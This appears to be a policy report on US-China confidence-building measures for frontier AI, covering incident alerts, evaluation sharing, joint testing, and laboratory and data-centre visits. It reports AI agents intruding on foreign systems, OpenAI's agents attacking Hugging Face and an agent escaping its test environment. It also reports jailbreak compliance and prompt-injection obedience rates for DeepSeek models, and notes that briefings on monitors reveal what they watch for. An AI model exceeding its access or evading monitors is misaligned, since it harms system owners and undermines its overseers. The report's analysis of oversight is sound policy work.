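| Definition of an incident | None published | If unauthorised access counts, there was something to report from 18 June |
| Severity threshold | None published | If only serious physical or economic harm counts, perhaps no alert at all |
| Named desk in each capital | None published; Bessent and He lead the talks | Hours saved, once someone had something to send |
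| Time limit | None published | Up to 80 days saved, depending on when the company noticed |
| Message format | None published | The portal's operators could act before anyone knew the full story |
| Protection of the contents | None published | The company would have had less to fear from reporting early |
| Law that makes companies report | In part, under domestic rules written for other purposes | The American government would have had to hear of it |

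The time limit looks like the most powerful of these measures, but it starts only when the company discovers the incident. Suppose a company has 72 hours from discovery to tell its own government, which then has 24 hours to tell the other country. If OpenAI had discovered the intrusion on the day it happened, Canberra would have known by 22 June. If OpenAI had discovered it only on 1 September, a hypothetical date, Canberra would have known by 5 September, five days earlier than it did. In that case, a duty to monitor agents and keep records of what they do would have helped much more than faster communication between governments.

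A reporting law would probably have made the most difference if the company had noticed the event early, because every later step depends on noticing it. But a report to an American agency doesn't reach the Australian government unless someone at the agency has a duty to forward it. If the event had met the California law's definition, the company would have had to report it to the state government by 3 July, counting from 18 June.

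A rule that governments keep these messages strictly secret could stop Australia from telling the people whose data the portal held about the intrusion. The rule would have to let the affected state inform its own citizens while withholding technical details that could help someone repeat the intrusion.

If the portal had been Chinese, an 84-day silence would have been much more dangerous. Technicians in Beijing might have found the intrusion in July, traced it to an American company and concluded that American intelligence was behind it. An explanation in September would then have sounded like an excuse. Xiao warns that when states distrust each other, a government may have too little time and information to tell a technical failure from an attack, and may retaliate for an accident.

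### Telling a rival about a weakness

An alert can reveal that a company's controls have failed, which model was involved and what that model can do. The two governments already suspect each other of exploiting such knowledge. On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy the output of American models, which China denied. China's national vulnerability database listed an alleged backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned the model internally. An American company might reasonably fear that a fault it reported honestly would appear in a similar announcement.

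The objection that alerts give away information is much weaker when the incident has crossed the border. If an American agent enters a Chinese server, the owner can already see the intrusion in the server's logs, so an alert reveals little beyond an explanation. But if an agent escapes its test environment and reaches only other American systems, an alert gives Beijing information it would not otherwise have about the kind of capability both sides compete over.

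An agreement that starts with cross-border incidents would therefore be easier to reach, but it would leave out some of the events that worry experts most, since the first time a laboratory loses control of a model, there may be no effect abroad. Bessent has mentioned uncontrollable autonomous agents as a possible topic for the dialogue, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The governments could discuss incidents with no effect abroad in general terms some months afterwards, and require alerts only when the other side is already affected.

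Triolo thinks an incident channel could stay useful during periods of tension, but that how long it lasted would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. At a minimum, each government would have to promise to use an alert only to respond to the incident, not as grounds for sanctions or as material for its own developers. Nobody could verify that the promise was kept, so a sender can protect itself better by leaving sensitive details out of the alert.

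### False alarms and false excuses

A government could attack on purpose and blame the software, as it could with a stray drone. This excuse is especially convenient when a private company built the AI agent and few outsiders can examine it. Bessent has made such claims from China harder to accept by saying publicly that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models, which he called dangerous.

The recipient shouldn't treat an alert as proof of the sender's innocence. It can then check whether the activity stops, whether the company helps restore the damaged system, and whether follow-up messages stay consistent with the victim's logs. An attacker can fake all of this, but only by giving up much of what the attack gained.

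A log of past alerts would help too. Suppose one foreign system in 20 has military value, and a state reports three accidents that all hit such systems. If agents strayed at random, the chance of this would be one in 8,000. Real agents don't pick targets at random, so the number is only a rough guide, but a government that repeatedly passed off deliberate operations as accidents would leave a visible pattern. The excuse would work best the first time, which is a good reason to establish what an ordinary notice looks like before a serious incident.

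The channel is less useful for dealing with deliberate attacks, Sisson's other category. An attacker who wants to stay hidden won't send an alert, and one who wants to make a threat doesn't need a special line. In these cases the channel is useful mainly for asking questions, and the answer will usually be a denial, which is also the weakness of the cyber contact points.

### Whether anyone answers

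China has a record of not answering American calls. The Straits Times reports that in 1999 American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, thinks both countries could easily set up a notification system but doubts that they will use it effectively. He also sees the lack of private-sector involvement as a gap.

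A written alert is more useful than a telephone call when the other side does not respond. If an American duty officer sends the hospital notice above and no one replies, the hospitals can still check their bookings, provided the Chinese desk passes the message on. A question, however, is useful only if someone answers it. The rules could let a duty officer acknowledge any message at once, without political approval, and give ministries longer to send a substantive reply.

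Chinese scholars have differed on how much trust this requires. Xiao (2025), replying to Sisson in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, called rebuilding basic trust "the only viable path forward" for confidence-building on AI. By September 2026 Xiao was proposing contact points despite the distrust. Sun goes further and says the alert system can begin without strategic trust, because it rests on an admission that both sides are vulnerable. Russia and the United States have continued to exchange missile-launch notices during the war in Ukraine, which supports Sun's view.

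Those notices have their own offices and formats, while the AI dialogue is part of the trade talks. This gives the dialogue two senior sponsors who meet often, but also ties it to their other disputes. In September Xiao advised both governments to avoid new technology restrictions just before a round of the dialogue. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, Washington further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, and China's Commerce Ministry, which had announced the dialogue, threatened countermeasures. The leaders met anyway, which is mildly encouraging, though they had many other reasons to meet. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* predicts more tension before the trade truce's January deadline.

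Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which he thinks complicates any cooperation, but he accepts that talks could help each side understand the risks and build some confidence. Sisson didn't expect a breakthrough in November either, but thought even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones.

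If McGuire is right, the governments should keep the alert desk separate from disputes over chips and limit its duties. They could staff it with permanent technical employees, restrict it at first to incidents that have crossed the border, and have each side send a test message every week. They could do this without settling tariffs or agreeing on a definition of superintelligence, but each government would need to name an office. Neither had publicly done so two months after agreeing to the channel.

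## Declaring and comparing how frontier models are tested

Besides alerting rivals after something has gone wrong, governments could try to reassure each other earlier by explaining how companies in their countries test frontier models before release. These tests, called evaluations, measure what a model can do or how it behaves. For example, testers might give a model 50 hacking exercises and count how many it completes.

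In 2023 OpenAI and a security research group at the University of California, Berkeley, held a workshop on confidence-building measures for these models. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence: Workshop Proceedings*, list hotlines and incident reports among the proposals, along with three measures on testing:

- System cards: a developer publishes a document on a model's intended uses, its limits and what happened when testers tried to make it misbehave.
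- Shared evaluations: developers exchange test material, such as dangerous requests that a model ought to refuse.
- Joint red-teaming: people from different companies or countries attack the same model together to find out what harm it could do.

Some participants stayed anonymous, but none of the named authors worked for a Chinese organisation, so the proposals were largely one side's guess at what both sides might accept.

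### What came of the proposals

System cards have become common. OpenAI and Anthropic publish one with each major model, mainly for customers, researchers and regulators. Chinese officials can read the cards too, but can't easily verify them. Shoker and colleagues point out that cards often describe a model before its final safety training, and outsiders usually can't use that version. They add that an adversary may have reasons to exaggerate or understate its models' abilities.

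The participants therefore wanted joint red-teaming to back up the cards. In August 2023, several American companies let visitors to DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, attack their models. The proceedings also cite Locked Shields, a NATO-linked cyber defence exercise that drew more than 2,000 experts from 32 countries in 2022. Neither event was a joint exercise between rival states, and the United States and China have not announced one.

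Shared evaluations have gone further, because several governments set up public institutes to test AI models and the institutes began working together.

### Three joint tests

The US Commerce and State departments hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024, according to NIST, the US standards agency. The network's members have since published three joint tests.

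| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Names withheld |
| Tasks | School maths, reading comprehension, questions in 14 languages | Harmful requests in ten languages; hacking | Agents in fraud and data-leak scenarios in nine languages; hacking |
| Led by | United States, Britain, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, Britain | Singapore, Britain |
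| Main difficulty | Small differences in method | Grading answers in different languages | Grading what agents did; faults in the test software |

The institutes chose an easy first test because they wanted to compare their methods more than to learn about the model. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that on the maths problems, the American team measured 96.4% accuracy and the Singaporean team at first measured 89.9%, although both showed the model the same eight worked examples. The institutes then compared code and logs, and found that they had set different limits on the length of answers and used different software to pick out the final number. After correcting for these differences, Singapore measured 96.2%.

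The teams deliberately used different instructions for the reading comprehension test. The same model scored 73.3 for the British team, 77.5 for the Singaporean team and 82.7 for the American team, which had spent extra time improving its prompts.

In the second test, an AI model graded the answers and people then checked its grades. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that the reviewers found discrepancies in several languages, especially ones with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. It also reports that reviewers working in the same language could read the same answer differently, even with detailed grading guides.

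The third test covered agents, which are models that plan and use software tools to finish a task. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) dates the test to July 2025. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that in roughly a quarter of cases, the AI graders disagreed with people about whether an agent had behaved safely, and that in most languages the AI graders were too lenient. In the hacking tests, models ran into bugs in the test environment on 13–40% of the tasks they failed. A low score on a dangerous task can therefore mean either that the model is harmless or that the test was broken.

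China took part in none of the three, although the second and third included tests in Mandarin. Australia ran some of the Mandarin tests in the second. The United States is not named among the participants in the third, but it remains a member of the group. The members met in San Diego in December 2025, renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and made Britain its coordinator, according to DSIT's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. In July 2026 the ten members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. They had just finished their first guidance on good practice, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

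Even these governments may want to withhold some information from each other. Thurnherr (2025) argued in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* that the British and American institutes should share some kinds of information with the network, withhold others and decide the rest case by case. China is developing its own arrangements. In May 2026 its national computer emergency team announced an AI cybersecurity testing initiative guided by several government agencies (Digital Policy Alert, *National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team announced initiative on AI cybersecurity*, 2026). Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, think China wants to build alternative institutions for governing AI. A direct exchange between China and the United States might be easier to arrange than Chinese membership of the network,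 which the United States helped to found.

### What a rival learns at each level of disclosure

A government can declare that companies test their models, how they test them, whether a model reached a danger threshold, or the full results. Suppose an American company gives a new model 40 tasks, each a step in an attack on a power grid, and the model completes 12. The company's rules require extra safeguards and a restricted release for any model that completes 10 or more.

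| Level | What the United States tells China | What China learns about safety | What China learns about capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tests take place | "The company tests for grid attacks before each release" | Someone is looking for the danger, if the statement is true | Almost nothing |
| 2. Method | "40 tasks, up to ten attempts at each; two engineers grade the results; the threshold is ten" | Whether the test would probably catch a dangerous model | Which dangers the company thinks are possible |
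| 3. Threshold | "The model reached the threshold, and the company has restricted access" | The company found the danger and says it acted | The model can do at least ten of the tasks |
| 4. Full results | "12 of 40", with the tasks and the model's working | Whether the company read its results correctly | Which steps the model can do, and how |

The first level reveals little, but it also provides little reassurance, because a careless company could truthfully make the same statement after a few hours of testing. The 2023 workshop suggested also disclosing who must approve a worrying capability and which capabilities need that approval. These disclosures also reveal very little, but they are slightly more useful because a rival then knows whom to ask.

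A score means little without the method used to get it. If a model has a 10% chance of completing a task at each independent attempt, it has about a 65% chance of completing it at least once in ten attempts. A company that allowed only one attempt could therefore make its model look much safer. Honest testers can also get different results. In the joint tests, the British and American reading scores were about nine percentage points apart, which would be almost four tasks out of 40. With a gap that size, one tester could record 12 completed tasks and another only eight, which could put the model below its threshold.

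At the third level, the rival learns that the company noticed the danger and restricted access. It can check part of this by seeing whether the public can still use the model. The main drawback is that repeated disclosures reveal the pace of progress. If the company says in March that its model fell short of the threshold and in June that the next one reached it, China knows roughly when American models became able to carry out these steps.

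The exact score adds little information. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian innovation ministry, recommends that testers publish a confidence interval, the range of scores they would expect on similar questions. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% interval of 74% to 89%. The same calculation for 12 out of 40 gives about 18% to 45%, or seven to 18 tasks, so a rival that already knows the model completed at least ten learns little more about the danger from the exact number. The list of tasks and the model's working reveal much more, because they would help an attacker repeat the 12 successful steps.

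Levels two and three therefore offer the best exchange in this example, if the company keeps the tasks themselves secret. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposes something similar for biological tests, with separate tiers for the public, trusted experts and the developer. ISED would also let evaluators share sensitive details with trusted governments, such as the network's members. These schemes are poorly suited to a rival government, which has good reason to ask whether a model is dangerous but might use the details in an attack. The safest approach is to give it what the public gets, plus the threshold result.

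*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outside evaluation of private models must protect the evaluator's tests as well as the owner's model, and that current methods protect the tests poorly. For example, the company Scale AI and the American government's testing centre developed DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions. Scale's head of policy says in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that the questions are withheld so that models can't have seen them before. If Washington gave Beijing the questions, Chinese developers could train their models on them, and the test would no longer be useful. US export rules also restrict some of the technical information that a weapons-related test might contain.

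Even the fourth level can't establish whether a model is safe in use, because a threshold result is stronger evidence that a company tested carefully than that its model will behave safely. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to generalize results much beyond the settings in which testers tried the model.

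### Testing a rival's released models

The United States can test many of the leading Chinese models without waiting for China to declare its own tests, because anyone can download them. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence) published an evaluation of three models by the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Agents built on it were also, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on American models to obey malicious instructions meant to divert them from their work. The centre later tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking as well.

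These tests resemble satellite photography more than an agreed flight, because the Americans needed no permission and their evidence didn't depend on DeepSeek's honesty. But they could examine only what DeepSeek had released. Testers can infer from a high failure rate that the safeguards were weak, but not whether the company had looked for the weakness, ignored it or missed it. They also learn nothing about any more capable model that the company is still testing in private.

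The Trump administration also presented the results as a reason to buy American. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said they showed that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The figures may well be right, but a Chinese company has little reason to take safety advice from a government that is using it to turn buyers away from the company's products. The company might be more receptive if the testers sent it the prompts that exposed the fault and gave it time to fix the fault before publishing.

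China's public responses to American pressure on Chinese models have been mostly political. When several governments barred DeepSeek from official devices in early 2025, China's foreign ministry objected to the politicisation of trade and technology. Xiao writes that in 2026 the Commerce Ministry accused Washington of double standards and "AI hegemonism" after Bessent suggested sanctions over the alleged copying of American models. She adds that American officials have considered further security reviews of Chinese models, while China's vulnerability database has published an accusation against Anthropic's Claude. In each case, a government looked for faults in a rival's product and announced them, or considered doing so, when relations were already poor.

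The United States and China don't have the same opportunities to test each other's models. Most of the strongest American models run on their developers' own computers, and OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in China. Chinese testers therefore depend more on system cards and other declarations. The United States can learn a good deal about released Chinese models without asking, so it would gain most from information about unreleased ones, which Chinese companies are least likely to discuss.

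### What Washington and Beijing have promised

The exchange on testing that Bessent spoke of in November would cover "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times. China's foreign ministry was vaguer in September, describing the dialogue as a way to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", as quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The Chinese account of the Shenzhen summit promised more cooperation on AI, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. The Straits Times' report of Bessent's television interview the next day mentions no agreement on testing.

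"Best practices" could mean a general description of good testing that refers to no particular model. Washington and Beijing could then keep Bessent's promise by swapping documents that each already publishes. An exchange would be more useful if each side described how its companies had tested the models they were about to release, but the US government may not know. At the end of September, six American technology companies signed a voluntary White House document pledging to monitor their systems and work with an independent auditor or evaluator. NPR reports that the document signalled no government regulation for now, and that outside evaluators already face conflicts of interest and an unequal relationship with the companies they assess. A Chinese official might reasonably question an American evaluator's approval if the company had chosen the evaluator.

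Xiao sees room for agreement on evaluation methods and on what companies should test before release, and suggests a joint technical group that meets regularly. She also wants meetings in third countries, because researchers worry that taking part could later make it harder for them to travel. In a separate essay, *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao lists exchanges on safety evaluation among several small steps that could build familiarity between experts.

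One such step could follow the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured the same nuclear explosions. The American and Chinese governments could choose a model that anyone can download and 40 harmless public tasks, test the model separately, and compare their scores and logs. The network's first exercise worked this way, with weekly meetings in October and November 2024. Neither government would reveal anything about its own best models. If the American team completed 30 tasks and the Chinese team 24, they could look for the reason in their prompts and software. Each could then more easily judge a later statement that a secret model had stayed below its threshold.

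### Would sharing safety methods help a rival build better models?

The 2023 workshop treated safety and performance as separate lines of research. In its example, a model's knowledge of nuclear physics is a capability, while its refusal to explain how to build a bomb is a safeguard. If the two are separate, companies can share their work on safeguards without revealing their work on capabilities. The proceedings offer some evidence that this is possible, since commercial laboratories have often published their safety tests while keeping secret the methods that make their models perform well.

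The distinction is much less clear for tests of agents. To find out whether a model could attack a power grid, testers have to get the best possible performance from it, and the prompts and tools they use to do this would also help a developer sell the model as an engineering assistant. Developers can also train agents on the same kind of simulated tasks that testers use to evaluate them, so a large set of realistic hacking exercises could help a rival train an agent that is better at hacking.

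*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) compares kinds of research by whether cooperation would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give the other side an opportunity to do harm. It concludes that shared protocols and research on verification may be suitable for cooperation. On this reasoning, rules for counting attempts, grading answers and reporting uncertainty are good candidates for exchange, while simulated power grids and collections of successful attacks are poor ones.

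The political scientist Jeffrey Ding describes a related problem in the history of nuclear safety. In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), he argues that states can share simple safety technologies without revealing much, but that sharing complex ones requires sustained contact between experts, which risks exposing secrets about the weapons. A grading rule is simple enough to share safely, but teaching another laboratory to find hidden faults in its agents may take months of work on real systems, and its engineers would learn much more than the test procedure.

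The risk of sharing also depends on what a rival already has. The network's published guidance for outside evaluators includes advice on drawing out a model's full abilities, so China would gain little from receiving that advice through an official channel. But American companies have a fair reason to keep unpublished techniques that improve performance to themselves.

The objection is weakest for methods for training a model to refuse dangerous requests. Criminals anywhere can use a Chinese model against American hospitals, so the United States would benefit if DeepSeek's models refused more often. A better refusal method might make those models easier to sell, but it wouldn't make them better at hacking. The protection for hospitals would be limited, because anyone who downloads a model can train it to stop refusing.

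## Proposals for visits to AI laboratories and data centres

Neither the United States nor China has made public any reciprocal government visit to a frontier AI laboratory. Xinhua and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* did not include visits among the results they reported from the September 2026 summit. President Trump told journalists afterwards that the United States was leading by at least a year and that he was "not looking to open it up".

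Two private groups have gone further, though neither could insist on seeing anything. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI* that a delegation from Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, visited OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco in October. The visitors had come to brief OpenAI's staff, whereas a worried government would want the hosts to do the explaining. A group of American and British experts and writers also spent nine days talking to people at DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and other Chinese companies. One of them warns in Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* that their hosts were doing their best to make a good impression. Someone the group had met told a Beijing newspaper anonymously that the trip was a good opportunity to spread the influence of Chinese models abroad.

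### Invited visits and treaty inspections

The most detailed plans for visits come from researchers who study how to verify a treaty on AI, so the plans usually assume that states have already agreed to a limit. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes that inspectors visit declared data centres to read chip identifiers, examine logs of the chips' activity and check security. It models the visits on nuclear arms treaties, under which inspectors made a limited number of tightly scripted visits to count items such as the warheads on a missile. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) considers a hypothetical treaty under which states would report where their advanced AI chips are and keep them only at declared sites.

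*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes much further, proposing that an international body continuously monitor declared data centres. If the body couldn't be sure that the chips weren't being used for banned training, the owner would have to switch them off, and inspectors might stay to check that they remained off.

In a confidence-building visit, the host invites the visitors and the two sides agree on a question. There is no limit to enforce, and nobody rules on whether the host has broken a promise. If the host keeps a room closed, the visitors leave less reassured, whereas under a treaty the refusal could be grounds for accusing the host of a violation. The United States and China have no agreement limiting AI training, so treaty inspectors would currently have no limit to check compliance against. On 8 September, Treasury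 Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause because, he said, the Chinese wouldn't pause.

The two purposes also need different amounts of evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) separates checking that declared uses of large data centres comply with the rules from checking that nobody has undeclared ones. The second check includes finding hidden data centres and large scattered collections of chips, which a tour of a declared building cannot do. A treaty without that check would be easy to evade, but an invited visit can still be useful without it if the visitors are worried about how a known company handles a known model.

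### A briefing on safety procedures

The simplest kind of visit consists only of talks. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) proposed, before the first session of the AI dialogue, that American officials open the session with a technical briefing on July's attack on Hugging Face and take questions from the Chinese side. The think tank quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who argues that honestly showing what American developers are seeing, and what they are doing about it, is a good way to influence China.

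Officials could give that briefing anywhere, but holding it at the laboratory would let visitors question the engineers who watch the systems as well as the managers who wrote the procedures. They could ask two engineers separately who is allowed to stop a training run at three in the morning, and compare their answers. They could also ask for a drill in which the company runs five harmless agents on an isolated network and the staff have to cut off one that the visitors pick, at a moment the visitors choose. A successful drill would show that the staff can stop an agent when they know visitors are coming, but not that they would notice one misbehaving on an ordinary night.

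A briefing mainly exposes the company's defences. Explaining how monitors caught an agent reveals what they look for, which would help an intruder avoid them. Visitors also learn who the key people are, and an intelligence service might later approach those people. The company can limit both risks by meeting outside its secure area, keeping phones out, and discussing only faults it has already fixed. The Hugging Face attack is a suitable topic because it is already largely public. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research have documented it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

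### Counting the chips in a data centre

Chips are the part of frontier AI most similar to tanks or missiles. They are physical objects, a large training run needs tens of thousands of them, and they sit in buildings that satellites can photograph. But satellites can't show how many chips are inside or what type they are.

Suppose a company declares 100,000 chips at one site. Visitors can check a random sample of the chips' identifiers instead of reading them all. If 1% of the declared chips are missing or of another type, checking 300 positions gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes an additional check, which compares the electricity the declared chips should use with what the site actually uses. If each chip and its share of the cooling needs 1.4 kilowatts (an invented figure), the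 site should use about 140 megawatts. A reading of 180 megawatts could mean nearly 30,000 undeclared chips, or an inefficient cooling system.

The count can then put a ceiling on training. If each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, the company gets 40% of that in practice, and a training run lasts 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, the total is:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ operations

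The 40% is an estimate. A cautious visitor would assume full use, which gives about 8 × 10²⁶ operations, and would allow for chips doing more operations per second when they calculate with less precise numbers. Doubling the length of the run doubles the total. Still, if the company claimed to have trained a model on this site in 90 days with ten times the cautious figure, the visitors would know that the claim was wrong or that the company had also used another site.

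A worried rival is more likely to suspect the opposite, that the company has trained a larger model than it admits, and the count is of little help in checking this. The racks would look the same whether the company had spent 3 × 10²⁶ operations on one very large model, spent them on thirty models of 10²⁵ each, or trained nothing and used the chips to answer customers. A model with 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, needs roughly 200 billion operations to produce one token, a word or piece of a word. Three months of answering customers at the same rate of use would therefore produce about 1.6 quadrillion tokens.

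The total number of operations used to train a model does not show how dangerous it is. Two companies could use the same number, one to train a weather model and the other to train a model skilled at hacking. Developers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations, so a ceiling that reassured a visitor one year might not do so the next.

Logs of chip activity would help inspectors tell whether a data centre is training a model or serving customers. Thousands of chips working in sync for weeks suggest training, while customer traffic rises and falls with the time of day. But inspectors could also learn from the logs when a company started its next model and how often the training run crashed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes checks built into the chips and others that use external devices, with confidential analysis of the data they collect.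 Both sides would have to trust the chip or device, and establishing that trust may take longer than arranging the visit.

A plain count exposes less, though visitors would still see the type of hardware, part of the network, the guards and the doors. In a building that rents out computing, they might also see which customers have their own caged areas. Hosts can limit what visitors see by covering labels and cages, using a fixed route, and putting the electricity meter outside the fence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also proposes that inspectors audit security. It suggests that they could easily confirm that chips are protected from theft, but would find it harder to confirm this for weights, the learned parameters that let anyone who has them run the model. To check how well the weights are protected, visitors would have to study the defences that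 a thief would need to beat, so this is a poor subject for a first visit.

Chinese companies have another reason to refuse. An identifier might show US officials that a chip had reached China in breach of US export controls, and the US could then penalise the supplier. The host could hand over a sealed list of identifiers and open only the 300 entries that the visitors picked, but even a few could reveal a supplier. China would probably want the US to promise not to use the count to enforce its export controls, and the US would find this hard to promise. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, it extended those controls to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. A count limited to data centres in China would also miss any chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

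### Testing a model on the host's machines

In a supervised test, the visitors bring the tasks and the host supplies the model and the computer. This kind of visit comes closest to showing what a rival most wants to know, such as whether a model can attack a power grid, but it also risks exposing the most valuable secrets.

The obvious risk is that visitors could copy the model's weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and would fit on a drive the size of a matchbox. The host can keep the visitors away from the machine, disconnect it from every network and show them only the test results. If the test has 40 tasks and the machine reports a pass or a fail for each, the visitors leave with 40 bits of information, or five bytes, which is too little to rebuild a model.

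The visitors also need to keep their tasks secret, so that the host can't train its next model on them. One solution is a sealed computer that experts from both sides have examined. The host loads the model and the visitors load the tasks, but neither can read what the other has loaded. Both sides then watch the storage being destroyed. A computer that both governments trusted would be difficult to build, especially as most advanced AI chips come from American companies.

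A host could also load the wrong model. To guard against this, it could give the visitors a digital fingerprint of the model before the test, a short code computed from all the weights. Changing even one weight changes the code, and nobody can work out the weights from the code. If the company later deploys a model with the same fingerprint, it has deployed the model that the visitors tested. But a company could submit a weak model, get a good result and keep a stronger one in another building. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore proposes that inspectors verify that models and their outputs were produced in the way the developer claims. For example, the visitors could pick a short stretch of the training records at random and have the host repeat that part of the training, under seal, to see whether it produces the same weights. This check still can't reveal a model that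 the company never declared.

Like any evaluation, a supervised test would provide little evidence about behaviour in other settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluations at Stanford, told NPR that widening a test from a model to a system to several agents adds many more sources of variation, and called the outcome "a mess". A model may pass a supervised test alone and still behave differently as one of several hundred agents working together, as OpenAI's agents were when they attacked Hugging Face.

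Governments already test foreign companies' models, with permission. OpenAI says in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* that it was among the first companies to sign voluntary agreements with the American and British government institutes. But a British official who learns something sensitive about an American model works for a close ally, so the arrangement is better evidence that such testing is feasible than that a rival would accept it.

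### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Ahead of the September talks, a commentary from China's state broadcaster argued that the United States should investigate its own companies and subject them to outside audits before asking China to disclose risks. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in outside evaluators with roughly the access of an employee, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. These pledges would partly meet the commentary's demand.

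Evaluators are partly in place at Anthropic. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October that six METR staff had company computers, office space and access to internal systems much like that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, but these are short pilots that give much less access than an employee has.

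| Evaluator and company | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged papers or model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Needs permission to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months; OpenAI picks the staff it may talk to |
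| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by reward | One run only; a second assessment awaits agreement on its scope |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of the company's alignment tests | Six weeks; can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

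OpenAI describes the access as deep, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes a list that includes source code, training data and intermediate versions of models. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves each member of the team. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, calls the four evaluators good choices but notes that none will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently fired say the terms make it easy for the company to hide things. They are in dispute with OpenAI, but the published terms support some of their claims. For example, Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

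Anthropic's terms are stronger on the point that would matter most to an outsider, because the company can't veto METR's findings. It can only require narrowly defined redactions, and METR may dispute a redaction in public without revealing what it covers. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, the company compares the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in large banks. The comparison overstates METR's independence, because a bank can't choose its regulator. Anthropic also named the consultancy Accenture as an embedded evaluator and will pay for its work, although the two already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators has called for a rule against such ties.

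These arrangements suggest an easier way to build confidence between governments than a foreign visit. China could send written questions to METR, whose staff have already seen the inside of the laboratory, without any Chinese official entering the building. METR could say which questions it was able to answer and what the company had withheld. Beijing would have to trust an American nonprofit, but at least the company couldn't suppress METR's findings.

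The evaluators' experience also shows the limits of short visits. When two METR researchers and a colleague from another nonprofit investigated the Hugging Face attack, they initially had two days at OpenAI, later extended to six. There were so many records that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. A foreign team with 48 hours and a less willing host would learn little from raw records and would do better to investigate one narrow question. It also couldn't expect to see what Anthropic withholds from METR.

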